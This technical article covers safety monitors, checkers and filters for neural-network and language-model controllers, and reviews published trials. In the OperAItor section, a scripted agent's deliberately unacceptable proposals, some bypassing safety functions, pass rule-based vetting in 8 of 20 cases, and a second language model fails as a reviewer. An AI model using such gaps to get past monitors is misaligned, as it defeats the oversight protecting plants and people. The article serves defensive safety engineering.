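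The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system. A motor can bring a pendulum back upright if it has tipped a few degrees, but past some angle the motor is too weak. Engineers can estimate the recoverable region with Lyapunov functions, which measure distance from balance and fall as a system settles. For simple systems, this method always gives a region smaller than the true one, so it errs on the side of safety. Where engineers lack adequate equations, the monitor may use fixed limits on speed or on distance from obstacles, whose reliability depends on the engineers' judgement.

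Nesti and colleagues run everything on one chip, divided by a *hypervisor*, software that keeps separate operating systems apart. The network runs under Linux, and the monitor, the simple controller, the sensors and the actuators are on the protected side. If the network's answer arrives late, the monitor can switch to the simple controller. This division limits the effects of software faults, but both sides still share a chip. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki treat processor cores with a common power supply and clock as one region that a single hardware fault can disable. Their isolated checker must be in a different region from its doer, which a single chip cannot provide.

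Returning control to the learned controller is a further problem. Suppose the simple controller takes over the tank at 9.80 m and returns control at 9.79 m. The learned controller could push the level back to 9.80 m within a second, and the two would alternate indefinitely. Returning control only at 9.50 m slows the cycle. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) proposes a rule that guarantees progress for a mobile robot whose monitor can reject an action only after the robot has carried it out. The rule uses a number that measures how far the robot is from completing its task and is zero at the goal. A rejected action can raise this number by at most a known amount, called a debt. The simple controller must lower the number by more than that amount before the learned controller may return.

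Suppose a bad action adds at most 3 units and the simple controller must remove 5. Each round then lowers the number by at least 2, so a robot that starts its first recovery at 40 can go through at most 20 more rounds. The proof depends on verified bounds for the actual machine, which Shahna and colleagues do not claim to have for their robot.

A single Simplex monitor has the same weakness as a single checker, because nothing exposes a mistake in its estimate of the recoverable region. The monitor also cannot react to a hazard its rules do not describe.

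### Two checkers that must both consent

The two-checker pattern adds a comparison between simple programs that engineers can specify. The SIL depends on the checkers, their sensors, the valve and the logic that combines the two permissions, and the network has no SIL. The catalogue places the doer and both checkers in separate hardware regions. The checkers run on different types of core and cross-check each other.

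Suppose the tank has an area of 5 m² and an inflow of up to 0.05 m³/s, so the level rises by up to 0.01 m a second. The valve takes 20 s to close. A command lasts for one cycle of 1 s before the checkers can refuse the next, so water may flow for another 21 s after they permit it. Each checker therefore permits a command only if

level + inflow × 21 s / 5 m² ≤ 10 m.

The outflow counts as zero, which is the cautious assumption. The table shows what happens when the network commands full inflow.

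| Situation | Level | Checker A calculates | Checker B calculates | Result | Highest level if the valve closes as soon as it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 9.78 m | 9.99 m | 9.99 m | both permit | 9.99 m |
| Everything works | 9.80 m | 10.01 m | 10.01 m | both refuse, valve closes | 10.00 m |
| Coding fault in B | 9.80 m | 10.01 m | 9.81 m | disagreement, valve closes | 10.00 m |
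| Valve takes 40 s | 9.78 m | 9.99 m | 9.99 m | both permit | 10.19 m |

In the third row, the programmer of checker B left out the closing time and wrote 1 s instead of 21 s. B permits the command but A rejects it, and a single rejection closes the valve.

If both checkers refuse, the network's command was dangerous. If only one refuses, one of the checkers is probably wrong, and the valve should stay shut until engineers have found the fault, because nothing would catch an error in the one checker still working. The exception is a level of 9.79 m, where the calculated result is exactly 10 m and rounding can make two correct checkers disagree.

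Comparing the calculated levels as well as the decisions reveals B's fault long before the level reaches 9.80 m. At 9.00 m, A calculates 9.21 m and B 9.01 m.

Now suppose B is correct but wear has slowed the valve, so it takes 40 s to close. At 9.78 m, both checkers still calculate 9.99 m and permit full inflow. The water can flow for 41 s, so the level could reach 9.78 + 0.05 × 41 / 5 = 10.19 m. Other full-inflow commands above 9.59 m could also take the level past 10 m, though by less. Neither checker has a coding error, but both use a closing time of 20 s in their calculations.

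The 10.19 m level is a worst case, in which the valve passes its full flow until it shuts. If the flow fell evenly as the valve closed, the level would stop at 9.99 m, but the designer cannot count on that.

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) state in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that a mathematical guarantee of this kind covers only the disturbances that engineers modelled and depends on accurate models and measurements. Two independent proofs based on a 20 s valve would both be valid, but neither would protect the tank.

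The best remedy is to measure the valve's closing time instead of assuming it. The valve's controls can time every closure and raise an alarm if one takes longer than 20 s. If the valve rarely moves, the timing has to come from proof tests. Another remedy is to base one checker on different reasoning. A float switch at 9.5 m needs no calculation and would close even the worn valve in time, because the level would rise by at most another 0.40 m, but the plant would lose the use of the top half metre of the tank.

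### Sensors, a safe state and time to act

The checkers need their own sensors. Suppose both checkers take the level from the transmitter that feeds the network, and that transmitter reads 0.2 m low. When the true level is 9.98 m, the network and both checkers receive 9.78 m, and the checkers permit an inflow that could raise the level to 10.19 m. If each checker had its own transmitter, the 0.2 m difference between the readings would reveal the fault.

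The checkers should also use a measured inflow, or always assume the maximum, because the actual inflow may differ from the one the network commands. If the network commands 0.02 m³/s when the level is 9.90 m, the rule gives 9.98 m and both checkers permit the command. But if the pump has stuck at full speed, the level could reach 10.11 m.

The checkers also need a safe state that the equipment can still reach. A closed valve is safe for this tank if the plant downstream can do without water. If the water cools a reactor, an empty tank is a second hazard, and opening and closing the valve may both be dangerous at the same time.

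A system can lose the ability to reach a safe state well before any harm occurs. In an example from Hess and colleagues, a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s towards an obstacle can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so it needs 6² / (2 × 5) = 3.6 m to stop. If it is 3 m from the obstacle at that speed, no command can prevent the collision. A checker therefore has to intervene while the vehicle can still stop, rather than wait for an actual violation.

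The time allowance must cover the whole chain from sensor to valve. If each check of the tank took 10 s because it ran a simulation, the rule would have to allow 31 s instead of 21 s, and the checkers would have to block full inflow above 9.69 m. Vyas and colleagues consider language models in the cloud suitable for supervisory decisions that can wait tens of seconds, and leave fast control to conventional equipment. The checks that protect the tank should not depend on such a model.

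### Keeping the plant running

A checker that refused every command would pass any test that counted only tank overflows, but the plant downstream would have no water. Milder versions of this problem are common because either of two checkers can stop the pump, so their unnecessary refusals add up.

Even correct refusals can make a plant nearly unusable. If the outflow is a steady 0.02 m³/s and the network keeps commanding 0.05 m³/s, the valve closes at 9.80 m, the level falls, the valve reopens at 9.50 m, and the cycle repeats about every three minutes. Frequent closing also wears the valve, which makes the 20 s assumption less reliable.

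A *safety filter* that alters commands minimally avoids most of this. Instead of refusing an unsafe command, it replaces it with the closest safe one. For the tank, rearranging the checkers' rule gives the highest safe inflow:

inflow ≤ (10 m − level) × 5 m² / 21 s.

The filter passes on the network's command or this limit, whichever is smaller.

| Level | Network commands | Checkers alone | Filter passes on |
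|---|---|---|---|
| 9.78 m | 0.0500 m³/s | permit | 0.0500 m³/s |
| 9.80 m | 0.0500 m³/s | refuse | 0.0476 m³/s |
| 9.90 m | 0.0500 m³/s | refuse | 0.0238 m³/s |
| 9.95 m | 0.0500 m³/s | refuse | 0.0119 m³/s |

With an outflow of 0.02 m³/s, the level settles at about 9.92 m, where the permitted inflow equals the outflow. The pump runs continuously, although the network never learns to command a lower inflow.

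Hess and colleagues describe the general method. Engineers define a function h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the boundary. For the tank, h is the remaining height, 10 m minus the level. At each step, the filter chooses the command closest to the network's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The remaining height may therefore shrink by at most a fixed fraction of itself per second, and the system slows down as it nears the limit. If the outflow counts as zero, dh/dt is −inflow / 5 m², and α = 1/21 per second gives the tank's rule. A function that makes this possible from every safe state is called a *control barrier function*.

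A filter that switches to the brakes at the last moment slows the vehicle at the full 5 m/s², starting 3.6 m from the obstacle. A barrier filter with α = 2 per second starts to slow it 6.6 m away and brakes more gently. It also avoids *chattering*, the rapid alternation between two controllers at the boundary.

Another type, the *predictive safety filter*, calculates a short future path at every step. It passes on the network's command if the vehicle could still stop in time afterwards. Engineers therefore need to know only that a stationary vehicle is safe, and do not have to work out the whole safe region in advance. However, the computer has to solve an optimisation problem before every deadline, and its model of the vehicle has to be accurate.

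If a filter is the only protection, the filter and any optimisation software it uses must meet the required SIL. Hess and colleagues caution that proving a region is safe can take as much effort as validating the controller itself. Simpler, hand-built regions are easier to justify, but they often restrict the controller more than necessary.

Although the tank's filter is a single line, it is still better to place it between the network and the two checkers and leave the checkers' rule unchanged. If the filter contains a mistake, the checkers refuse its command and the plant loses production instead of overflowing the tank. The filter should also aim slightly below the checkers' limit, for example at 9.95 m instead of 10 m. Otherwise every command it reduces lies exactly on that limit, where a rounding difference can cause a refusal.

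The filter also uses a valve closing time of 20 s, so it does not correct that assumption. With the lower target level, the water settles at about 9.87 m. Suppose the outlet then becomes blocked and the pump sticks at 0.02 m³/s. Checkers that use the measured inflow permit it to continue until the level passes about 9.92 m. If the valve then takes 40 s to close, the level could reach 10.08 m.

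## Trials of learned controllers behind a second channel

Engineers can test these arrangements by making the learned controller misbehave and recording what the second channel does. Since 2025, a few groups have published such trials on systems ranging from a laboratory pendulum to a simulated chemical plant.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex arrangement on two machines and published the results as a preprint in September 2025 and in a journal in 2026. One machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, keeps the rod upright by adjusting the motor every 4 milliseconds. The monitor combines the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm into one index, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to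 recover it. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls below 0.1.

In the published test, the rod received a push and the network's response made it less stable. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. To check the recoverable region, the researchers sampled states along its edge in simulation and varied the model's parameters by 5%. The simple controller did not fail from any of these states.

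The paper describes a gap in its monitor. The monitor checks the present state, but one bad command could push the rod out of the recoverable region before the next check. It should therefore check a prediction of the next state. The tested version leaves this out to save computing time and because the true recoverable region is larger than the estimated one. The problem never arose in the experiments.

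Timing was also tight. In 10,000 timed cycles, the network's slowest answer took 3.976 milliseconds, which left 0.6% of the time allowed. Those cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test might have included late answers. A late answer is not dangerous by itself, because the monitor checks for a fresh one and can switch controllers if none arrives.

The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20 m corridor with two bends. A laser scanner measured the distance to obstacles ten times a second. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was near and to 1 m/s when it was nearer. If the obstacle was nearer still, the monitor stopped the rover until a person released it.

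| Fault introduced | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant command near the top speed of 3 m/s, straight at a wall | The monitor cut the speed in stages and the rover stopped before the wall |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the moving rover | The monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Network's speed commands doubled, as an attacker might do | The rover reached the end of the corridor, and the monitor limited its speed at times |

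Nesti and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each test. The third result is also weaker than it looks, because the safety zones at the rover's sides were not designed for the speeds tested. The team kept these zones small to avoid needless stops in a corridor only two metres wide, and justified this by noting that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. The doubled commands in the third test went up to 2 m/s.

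The network and the monitor also depend on the same scanner. If the scanner overestimated a distance, the network would keep driving and the monitor would not stop it. The researchers did not test sensor faults, and they recommend a separate module to detect them. Three of the seven researchers own shares in the company that makes the hypervisor used in both trials.

### Five ways of vetting a language model's commands

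*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tests a language model as the operator of a simulated chemical plant. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone, and a distillation column separates the product. Eight conventional control loops run the plant, and eleven independent safety functions can override any command. When monitoring software detects a fault, the language model may propose up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump, reducing the feed or changing a controller's target. The model cannot alter or bypass the safety functions.

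Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of deciding whether a proposal goes ahead:

- **No vetting.** The plant carries out any command that it can execute.
- **Second language model.** Another call to the same model reviews the proposal against written criteria.
- **Simulation.** A copy of the plant runs 30 minutes ahead with the proposal, and software compares the result with doing nothing.
- **Rules.** Fixed checks establish whether the proposal cites genuine plant data, names the hazard, stays within the model's authority and follows procedure.
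- **Rules and simulation.** The proposal must pass the rules, and a simulation must not show it crossing a safety limit or losing much of the safety margin.

The 20 scenarios drew on ten kinds of fault, with up to three at once. Without the language model, 18 of them ended in a plant stop. The table gives the number of stops for each combination. In the first row, the model could act again every five minutes. In the other rows, it acted once per fault, unless a new serious alarm or pump failure followed.

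| Model proposing the commands | No vetting | Second language model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Total in 100 runs | 43 | 46 | 38 | 32 | 36 |

Every combination did better than leaving the faults alone, but vetting by a second language model did no better than no vetting. Vetting by the rules led to the fewest stops, mostly because of its effect on Llama, the smallest model. The choice of vetting method hardly mattered for Qwen and Mistral. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

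The improvement with Llama may come from guidance rather than from catching bad commands. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without vetting, but with the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form it had to fill in and the reasons it received for rejections steered it towards a useful command.

In one scenario, a drum that holds liquid for the column was leaking. GPT-5 nano without vetting lowered the drum's target level, which made the plant draw even more liquid from it. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when nobody intervened. With vetting by simulation, the plant reduced its feed instead and kept running until the leak ended. In four other scenarios, which involved a loss of cooling, none of the single commands that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits, so a checker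 could only help by handing the problem to a person.

Simplifications in the trials limit how far the results apply to a real plant. The simulation used for vetting was an exact copy of the plant, so it could not contain an error like the wrong closing time for the tank's valve. The plant's clock also stopped while the model and the checker worked. An average decision took 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without vetting and 405 seconds for Mistral with simulation. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops 414 seconds later. Detecting that fault took up to two minutes in a separate test, so Mistral's average decision would come too late.

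The safety functions were also idealised. They read the true state of the simulated plant rather than its sensors, so sensor faults could not affect them. A plant stop is usually the safe outcome, so the table measures production kept rather than accidents avoided. Fewer stops suggest fewer demands on the safety functions. But all twenty scenarios began with a fault, so the trial does not show how often a language model would disturb a plant that was running normally.

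In a separate test, more directly relevant to safety, a scripted agent made a deliberately unacceptable proposal in each of the 20 scenarios. The rules blocked 12 and let eight through. Of the 12 blocked proposals, four would have bypassed a safety function, six asked for emergency measures without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure.

### When two networks make the same mistake

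A second call to the same language model relies on the same training as the first, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the two may err together. In the repeated-decision runs, the reviewing model approved some proposals that led to a stop and rejected others that might have prevented one. Using a different model may not help much. In a further test on six difficult scenarios, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes kept requesting more liquid from the drum as it ran empty, although both had information about its contents.

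In a larger study of question answering, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one public set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different providers.

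The 60% is the share of joint errors that match. It does not say how often two models are wrong together, and a designer needs both figures. For two learned channels that must agree,

undetected errors = p × q × s,

where p is the probability that the first channel is wrong, q is the probability that the second is then wrong too, and s is the probability that the comparator cannot tell the two wrong answers apart. Suppose p is 1% and q is 15%, the value for pairs of programs by coding agents. If s is 60%, about 9 errors in 10,000 go undetected. If the two channels failed independently, q would also be 1%, and the figure would be 0.6 in 10,000.

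For a decision with only two outcomes, such as "stop" or "keep running", s is always 100%, so the benefit of the second network depends only on q. Engineers can measure q only by running both networks on the same realistic demands. Success on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of q on rare ones, because both networks may have seen few rare examples. A second channel that applies a rule to a measured level or distance can still make mistakes, but not because of gaps in training data.

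### Two boards that watch for people

A safeguard for robots shows how two learned channels can meet many of the usual requirements for redundancy and still leave q unknown. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use two matching computer boards, each of which runs a neural network that detects people in camera images. If a person comes too close, the robot stops. The minimum distance is

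top speed × response time + 1.5 × braking distance.

A language model helped to derive this rule from the text of ISO 13849-1 during design. Engineers are meant to check the derivation, because a mistake would put the same wrong distance on both boards. In operation, the rule runs as ordinary code.

The researchers timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes, one with a partly hidden worker and one with several people. The average response took 35 to 40 milliseconds and the slowest took 58. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, 58 milliseconds adds about 12 cm to the minimum distance. Slower responses are possible, and 10,000 cycles cover only about six minutes of operation.

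They also introduced four faults and measured how long the system took to detect each one and to recover.

| Fault | Detected after | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the regular signal between the boards | 52 milliseconds | 40 seconds |
| Neural-network processor hangs | 2 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 milliseconds | 40 seconds |
| Sensor fault | 2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

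The system deliberately takes two seconds to respond to a sensor fault so that it doesn't react to brief disturbances. A person walking at 2 m/s covers 4 m in that time, so protection depends on the other board. Only one board is working during a 40-second restart as well. Huang and colleagues conclude that the restart never compromises safety, but this is true only if the remaining board has no fault and its network detects the person.

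The reported results omit the most important figure, which is how often the network misses a person. Nothing in the design makes the two networks different, so if one board misses a worker, perhaps because of an unusual posture, the other may well miss the same worker. The regular signals and voltage checks would still show both boards as healthy.

Huang and colleagues also tried networks that detect unfamiliar objects and dangerous behaviour, running them on a separate workstation. On a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the networks averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and one of the object tests scored 0.45. These functions are far from ready to be used for protecting people. The researchers aim at performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which corresponds roughly to SIL 2, but they do not claim certification.

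### A robot that must not lose power

The vision safeguard relies on the robot being safe once it stops. In a feasibility study of August 2026, Ding and colleagues examined a case where this is harder to achieve. Their humanoid robot carries small cubes between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell, with a light curtain guarding the open side. If someone breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller radios a stop command to the robot.

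The usual last step in stopping an arm bolted to the floor is to cut its power. Without power, a walking robot would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as its balancing program keeps working. Ding and colleagues call this problem the *fail-passive gap*, because machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. In their cell, a program on the robot receives the stop order and tells the balancing program to halt the robot and keep it upright. The robot does the same if the radio link fails. Stopping in mid-step, with one foot on the ground, is especially demanding.

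Established methods can rate everything up to the point where the stop order leaves the controller. In the Siemens reference example, the emergency-stop button and the controller together have a PFH of 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, well within the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷. The robot's own reaction has no known failure rate, so the complete function has no SIL. To keep the complete function within that limit, the reaction could fail dangerously at most 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 32 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3,600 years on one robot.

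The on-board computer that receives the order is not safety-rated either. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but the researchers leave the scanner out of the safety argument because nobody has established how independent it is or how many of its failures the system would detect.

A comparator that finds a fault in the balancing program cannot respond by switching the robot off, so a second channel is not enough by itself. Another controller has to take over and keep the robot standing, as in the Simplex arrangement, and that controller needs its own rating. Ding and colleagues describe work by another group that trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely, so that it can intervene in time. The network outputs a probability, so it cannot guarantee a safe stop.

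### Learned controllers in daily use

Companies have also used learned controllers on equipment that has a simple fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Google DeepMind, 2018) describes a system that cooled some of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those predicted to use the least. Software in the cloud checked the choice against the data-centre operators' safety constraints, and the control system on site then checked it against its own. Operators could leave the automatic mode at any time, and the conventional rules would take over.

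Google DeepMind's controller is close to the arrangement with two checkers. It makes one decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, but only the commands that should have been rejected tested the checks. The account leaves out how many of these there were and whether the two lists of constraints came from separate sources. Google DeepMind put the energy savings at about 30% on average, which shows that the checks left the controller enough freedom to be useful.

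The Japanese control-system manufacturer Yokogawa announced in 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The plant's owner adopted it for regular use in 2023. The conventional safety systems stayed in place. The announcement focuses on stable operation and energy savings, and does not give the number of times those systems had to act.

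Even if no dangerous failure occurred in the 35 days (840 hours), the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 / 840, or 3.6 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 360 times the limit for SIL 1. This is not an objection to the project, because the SIL applies to the safety systems.

### Whether any trial supports a SIL

For a function that acts on demand, showing with 95% confidence that the PFD is below the upper limit for its SIL takes about 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. The table compares the published results with these numbers. It counts each kind of test once because most of the reports do not give the number of runs.

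| Trial | Result that bears on a safety function | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | One recovery after a push | PFD below 95% |
| Rover | Three faults, no collision | PFD below 63% |
| Rules in OperAItor | 8 of 20 unacceptable proposals got through | No SIL, since the observed rate of 40% is four times the SIL 1 limit |
| Vision boards | Four kinds of fault, all detected | At least 47% of such faults detected, and nothing about missed people |
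| Humanoid | Published failure rates for the button and the controller | SIL 3 is possible for those parts, and the robot's reaction has no rating |

None of the trials supports even a SIL 1 claim for a complete function. They were meant to show that the mechanisms work, and the pendulum and rover trials showed this.

SIL 1 would not take many more tests, since throwing a box in front of the rover 30 times would take an afternoon. But the tests would have to resemble the demands that occur in real use, and 30 trials with a box in one corridor would show little about how the rover responds to a glass door or a child running in from the side. With a learned controller, the demands also depend on how the controller fails. A retrained network may approach the limits in new ways, so an unchanged monitor can face situations that earlier tests did not include.

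When the checker is also a learned model, the count of demands has to start again each time that model is updated. Vyas and colleagues warn that providers may change cloud models without notice. They recommend recording the model version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The replay can reveal a decline in performance, but a fixed set of known faults can't replace thousands of new demands.

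Rule-based checkers take much less work to test. Engineers can generate thousands of dangerous commands by script and run them through the checker without the language model, and changing the model does not change the checker. The checker would need to correctly refuse 3,000 of these commands in a row to reach the SIL 3 figure. The rules in OperAItor let through eight of the first 20 dangerous commands, so engineers would first have to find out why.
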